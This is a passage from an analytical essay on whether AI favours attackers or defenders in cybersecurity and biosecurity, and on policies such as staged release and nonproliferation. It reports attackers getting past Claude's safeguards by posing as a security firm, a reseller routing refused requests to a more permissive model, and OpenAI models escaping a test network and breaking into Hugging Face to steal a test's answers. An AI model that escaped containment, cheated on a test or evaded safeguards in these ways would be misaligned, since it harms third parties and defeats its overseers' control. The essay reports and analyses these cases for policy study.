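He found no sign that the extra discoveries had slowed repairs. The companies fixed flaws reported by an outside program as quickly as before, and the main Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass on a fix. These are well-staffed organizations, though, and the figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. The volunteers in Anthropic's open-source count had a very different experience.

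Attackers do not seem to have used the additional disclosures. The share of the companies' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 percent, while the number exploited did not clearly change. So Mythos mostly found flaws that nobody was using. Some of them might otherwise have been used in zero-day attacks in 2027, but the number of such attacks had not fallen by the time the study ended. The data are also too sparse to detect a moderate rise or fall in attacks, and Mosk could not see when users installed the patches.

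After the project began, independent researchers who had worked only on the 13 organizations' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it, but about 2.5 times as many as before in other companies' products. This change in where they looked may have brought some of the benefit to companies that never had the model.

Access has widened since. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. The Hacker News reports a test of these levels on 50 hacking tasks, using the company's Opus 5.5 model. The safeguards blocked every task for ordinary customers and 46 for people approved for defensive work. They blocked none for approved "red teams", whom organizations hire to attack their own systems, and the model completed 34. The defensive level was therefore still quite restrictive, while the red-team level offered almost no protection against a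 customer who had lied about their job. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### What attackers have done with AI

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, and to write the ransom demands. Three months later Anthropic described a more ambitious operation by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group aimed Claude Code at about 30 companies and government agencies and let it do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The group got past the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing authorized tests. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded,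 and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. It could not determine whether AI had made attacks more frequent, since better detection could also increase the number recorded.

The evidence has since grown stronger. In May, Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026) covered the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

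On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Attackers had built a system that turned security patches into exploits with no person involved (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026). The system also launched the attacks (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). This attack system is a real example of the third row of the hospital table. State-backed and criminal groups are also using several AI agents together to move faster through the stages of a break-in (Arghire, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, 2026).

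Attackers have exploited at least two of the flaws that Anthropic's program found. One was in the file-sharing software Rejetto HFS and let an intruder bypass the login and run commands on the server. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reported in October that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck tracked is less than half a percent, while attackers exploit about one percent of vulnerabilities in general.

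### Saxe's case for broad access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) argues that restricting closed and open AI models makes everyone less safe. He writes that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, and that they control the software under attack. They can therefore search a program for flaws before releasing it. This is his best point, because nobody has to install a patch for a flaw that a company removes before release.

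Saxe also thinks attackers have less to gain from AI than defenders do. A skilled team can already break into almost any organization by ordinary means, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools. Criminals have been able to use AI to write deceptive messages for several years, yet they have not completely changed how they work, and "the sky has not fallen." Attackers can also download open-weight models, which were only months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks in AISI's tests. Saxe expects them to avoid closed models because the companies running those models can monitor them and cut them off. He would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, and have American laboratories publish stronger open-weight models.

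Saxe published this on July 1, and the investigations available then mostly supported him. Kutscher had written that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI." Most intruders got in through the weaknesses Saxe wants defenders to fix first, such as old software and accounts without two-factor authentication.

The strongest evidence against him is Google's November report, which describes attackers using automation in real attacks for the step that had given slow organizations some time. One such system does not show that attackers in general have become far more capable, but it does show that their lack of progress up to July was a poor guide to the following months. Mosk's finding that exploitation did not rise doesn't save the argument, because attackers did not have Mythos during his study. The finding supports giving defenders a head start, but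 it doesn't show what would happen if everyone had an unrestricted version.

The Chinese operation of 2025 complicates both sides' arguments. The hackers used a closed, monitored model, which Saxe thought unlikely. But the monitoring worked as he would hope. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, no company could have noticed.

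Saxe's two proposals therefore need separate answers. Monitored access to closed models is close to what Anthropic now offers, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how strict the checks should be. Saxe concedes that open weights would give attackers capability that nobody could monitor. He accepts this because he thinks it would be more dangerous for democracies to run their servers on models that China indirectly controls. That danger is plausible, but he gives no estimate of either risk.

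His claim that skilled attackers gain little also doesn't cover unskilled ones. The criminal who attacked 17 organizations did work that would normally have taken a team. If AI lets many more people do the same, the number of attackers could grow faster than defenders' ability to install patches.

### Why there is no single standard to adopt

Encryption let defenders solve one problem for everybody. Once cryptographers agreed on AES, any program could use it, and users didn't have to work out which keys an attacker might guess. Faster computers helped attackers, but longer keys more than made up for that. Organizations took years to switch to AES, and faulty code could still undo its protection, but they could all use the same finished design.

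Each program has its own flaws, so a patch to Firefox doesn't protect a hospital's scheduling software. Programmers also add new flaws whenever they change a program. Better AI helps the attacker search for flaws too, so the defender has to keep searching with AI that is at least as good. As a result, the defender may never reach the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where she has found every flaw.

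The closest thing to AES would be a way of writing software that rules out a whole class of mistakes. Memory-safety flaws, such as the overflowing 100-character space, account for 36 percent of the vulnerabilities in the products of Mosk's 13 organizations. Some newer programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these flaws automatically. Rewriting old programs in them has usually been too expensive, but AI could make it affordable. Anthropic's August fund pays for designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

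Other flaws would remain. For example, no programming language can prevent a program from letting a nurse open the payroll unless somebody has specified who is allowed to see what. Mosk found that disclosures of such flaws rose about as much as the rest once companies had Mythos, so AI can help find them, but people will still have to fix them one program at a time.

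## AI in biology, and AI that acts by itself

Biology is one of the fields where AI least resembles encryption, because health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time, while a software company can send a patch to a million machines for little more than it costs to send it to one. The other large difference is that an AI agent plans and carries out tasks by itself and can do things its user never intended, while an encryption program does nothing unless someone uses it.

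### Why a contagious pathogen favors the attacker

An attacker can start an epidemic by infecting only a few people, because the pathogen then copies itself, whereas reading a million people's encrypted messages usually requires attacking a million phones. If 100 people catch the disease at first and cases double every week, there will be about two million cases after 100 days. Growth slows only when people avoid one another, become immune or die.

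Defense takes longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine about two days later. But Britain did not give the first dose of a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, until December 8. By then more than 1.5 million people had died of Covid-19. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

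An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Researchers would still have had to wait to see whether vaccinated volunteers fell ill less often than others, and factories would still have had to make billions of doses.

Biological attacks are also hard to carry out. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993, it used a harmless strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Anthrax sent through the American mail in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, though he died before any trial.

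Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A contagious weapon could kill far more people, but it would also threaten the attacker's own side. That deters most states and most terrorists, though not someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

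Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. The researchers randomly chose which participants could use the leading AI models, with the safety filters turned off, and which had only the ordinary internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments.

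Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent of the other group, although that difference could be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

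The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the work. But bad advice from the AI models was also a problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, joining the right pieces of DNA. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested other pieces and then used the wrong ones.

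Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent from the original count. But those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else to the same rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Only a new trial could show how many more beginners would now finish.

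AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. AI models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of the models. On a long written virology exercise, however, AI gave the beginners no advantage. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

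Laboratory skills vary greatly in how long they take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that basic handling takes days to learn with a teacher or weeks alone, and that learning to carry out a complete procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different conditions, or to work out the cause of an undocumented kind of failure, can take years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

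The trial gives some support for that argument and some reason to doubt it. Most participants failed even though the researchers had given them a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find the materials, set up the laboratory and connect all the steps without being noticed. But 9 of the 153 participants, about 6 percent, finished the core tasks. At that rate, many people would succeed if thousands tried.

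### Experts and state laboratories

People who already have the skills and a laboratory may gain more from AI than beginners do. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts test Claude Mythos Preview. Their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's assessment. The model saved the experts a meaningful amount of time but did not reliably produce new insights.

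Warnings about later models have been stronger. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but said it was uncertain about this.

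These are a company's judgments of its own products, and Turner (2026) warns in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that such tests are far from measuring real-world risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies nevertheless added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could lead either to treatments or to weapons. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help.

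In another case, a reseller served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. If Claude would refuse a request, the reseller's software sent it to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the reseller was back within days. One company's safeguards may therefore only lead a determined user to switch to another company's model.

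Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. When it searched a month of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably distinguish a weapons researcher from a vaccine researcher, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

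### Biological defenses and who can provide them

Controlling the materials lets defenders act before an attack. To build a virus from its published sequence, most people would need to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. DNA is a physical product with a limited number of suppliers, so it is easier to control than a file of model weights.

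But DNA screening in the United States has been largely voluntary. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still found gaps in screening and in the federal rules for risky research.

AI can help both attackers and defenders here. In 2025, Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The scientists worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins. Screening is one part of biology that works much like computer security, because the companies could install the fix as a software update.

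If screening fails, early detection can limit the damage. Laboratories can look for new pathogens by reading the genetic material in sewage or samples from travelers. If cases double every week, finding an outbreak four weeks earlier means the response begins when one-sixteenth as many people have caught the disease.

Faster vaccines would help too. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. Most of the time saved would have to come from preparing trials and factories in advance. Even then, the outbreak in the earlier example would have reached two million cases before the first dose.

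Cleaner indoor air comes closest to giving defenders the advantage they have with encryption, because filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If cleaner air prevented 60 percent of those infections, each person would infect one other (2.5 × 0.4), and the outbreak would stop growing. Preventing more than 60 percent would make it shrink. However, cleaning the air requires equipment in a very large number of buildings, and it does nothing about diseases that spread in other ways.

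| Defense | Where AI can help | What needs public money or rules |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Recognizing altered dangerous sequences | A legal duty to screen, so that buyers cannot choose a careless supplier |
| Early detection | Finding a new pathogen among millions of harmless sequences | Regular sampling and staffed laboratories |
| Vaccines and treatments | Designing candidates | Trials, spare factories and delivery |
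| Cleaner indoor air | Very little | Building standards and equipment |

The argument that defenders outnumber attackers is much weaker in biology than in computer security, because millions of people with an AI biology assistant could not each test and make their own vaccine. The people who can use AI for such defenses mostly work in laboratories and companies that an AI developer could vet, although strict vetting might exclude good scientists in poor countries.

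Private companies also have little reason to pay for most of the items in the last column. A factory that stands idle until a pandemic earns nothing, and a school that cleans its air protects many people who never enter it. Governments would have to pay for much of this work. It would also protect people from natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted even if AI helps attackers very little.

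### The test that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models, including an unreleased prototype, broke into another company while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks, so that it could measure the most they could do. The test computers had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) describes what happened next:

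1. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software on that server and exploited it.
2. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test.
4. They used stolen passwords and other unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems, and took the answers from its database.

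*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited. Observers told Booth that the attack was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

Others thought that description misleading. The computer security professor Alan Woodward says the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In his view, it simply cheated (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*).

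Woodward is right that the case is no evidence of malice or rebellion. But Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in with or without malice, and nobody at OpenAI wanted it. The models pursued their assigned goal by means their operators had tried to rule out. An encryption program can contain a mistake, but it can't look for a way around its restrictions as these models did.

### Why more copies mean more accidents

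The formula for misuse introduced earlier counts the people who might deliberately cause a catastrophe. With autonomous AI, people who mean no harm can cause one too. Suppose agents carry out *m* risky jobs a year, and each has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe by accident. If all these chances are independent, the yearly risk becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − q)^m

As an invented example, suppose nobody misuses the technology, so *p* is zero. Agents do a million risky jobs a day, and each job has a 1 in 10 billion chance of ending in catastrophe. The yearly risk is about 3.6 percent. With ten times as many jobs, it rises to about 31 percent, even though each job is as safe as before. Checking customers' backgrounds would not reduce this risk, because every user is already honest.

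Only jobs in which an agent could do serious damage belong in this count. An agent that sorts photographs on an isolated computer can do little damage, while one with hacking skills and access to a power company's network could do a great deal. The risk depends on what operators let their agents reach, and more operators means more people making that decision. The models got out even though OpenAI had a security team and an isolated test network, and a small company in a hurry might have neither.

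The chances are also not independent, because copies of a model share the same weights and therefore many of the same faults. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed in testing and then affect thousands of copies at once, for example after an update to software they all use. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the break-in, which nobody could have done with a published model.

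Wide access to AI can also help contain an accident. Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, and they were already investigating it with open models when OpenAI contacted them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as proof that every defender needs broad access to AI. His company's business depends on open models, but its response is a real example of a defender using them. The response shows that defenders need capable models, though not necessarily that everyone should be able to run the most capable ones.

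### The danger of leaving agents to a few

Having fewer operators would reduce accidents only if those operators were careful enough. The Hugging Face break-in came from a leading laboratory and involved a model the public could not use, so limits on public access would not have prevented it. If one company ran most of the world's agents, a single fault in its training could also affect nearly all of them.

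Those few holders might also abuse their position. Governments have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order or tell the public about it. Control over encryption let the NSA read messages, but it did not provide a substitute for these workers. Someone who controlled enough obedient AI agents would need far fewer people's cooperation.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, and think this threat could deter such attempts. Deterrence depends on rivals discovering the project in time and judging it correctly, since an attack based on a mistake could start a war. It also wouldn't protect citizens from a government that uses AI against them.

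Several competing holders make it harder for one to dominate, but competition may push each to take more risks. Outside inspection could reduce both problems, because inspectors can check how a company runs its agents without being able to run those agents themselves. After the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to assess the models' behavior independently, though the decision to invite them was OpenAI's own.

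### Four policies and what each assumes

Governments and companies can respond in several ways. A developer can release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic says this let it offer the model for other uses. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers," the periods between the first model with a dangerous capability and the wide spread of that capability.

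In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience, meaning defenses that limit the harm whichever model an attacker uses. Hendrycks and colleagues favor nonproliferation. They would track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft and build safeguards into the models.

| Policy | What it depends on |
|---|---|
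| Staged release | The developer can recognize a danger before release, tell honest users from dishonest ones and prevent theft |
| Adaptation buffers | The buffer is long enough to build defenses, and governments use it |
| Resilience | Defenses improve as fast as attacks, and society can recover from the worst one |
| Nonproliferation | A few holders can keep the capability from others as it gets cheaper, and will not abuse it |

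Toner objects to nonproliferation mainly because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could guard the large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Chip controls can limit who builds the largest new models, but they can't permanently keep people from an old capability that now runs on a laptop.

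An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University adds that even real nuclear controls required an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

These are good reasons to doubt that restrictions could last forever, but a delay could still be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want time to stockpile protective equipment, and Toner supports limited efforts to postpone the spread. They disagree mostly about how long restrictions can work and how much surveillance would be justified to maintain them.

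The greatest weakness of Toner's plan is that the buffer may be too short. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. If the gap in biology is similar, there would be enough time to update DNA screening software but not to build vaccine factories or improve the air in a country's schools. Those projects would have to begin years before a model showed the dangerous ability.

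Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. More than a year later, Anthropic reported that its own model had this ability, and Gounder described gaps that remained in DNA screening. Toner also accepts that AI might advance too fast for her approach to prevent a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because organizations are slow to change how they work. That would give defenders time, but attackers don't have to wait for hospitals or governments to adopt AI. Physical laboratory work slows attackers too, which is the best reason to think Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, resilience, could work in biology. It is less convincing against a pathogen that could kill a large share of humanity before a vaccine arrived, because society might not get a chance to learn from the first attack.

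Resilience can be combined with restrictions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI models can do. Toner counts DNA screening as adaptation, but screening also restricts access to a dangerous material. In biology, restricting access to DNA may work better than restricting AI models, since a weapon needs physical materials whichever AI helped to design it.

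All four policies deal mainly with people who misuse AI. Toner says her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control, a problem people have no comparable experience with. Some of the same measures would still help. For example, keeping computers well patched gives an escaped agent fewer computers to move to. To prevent accidents, operators also need to limit each agent's access and monitor its actions, even when the person who gave it the task is trustworthy.
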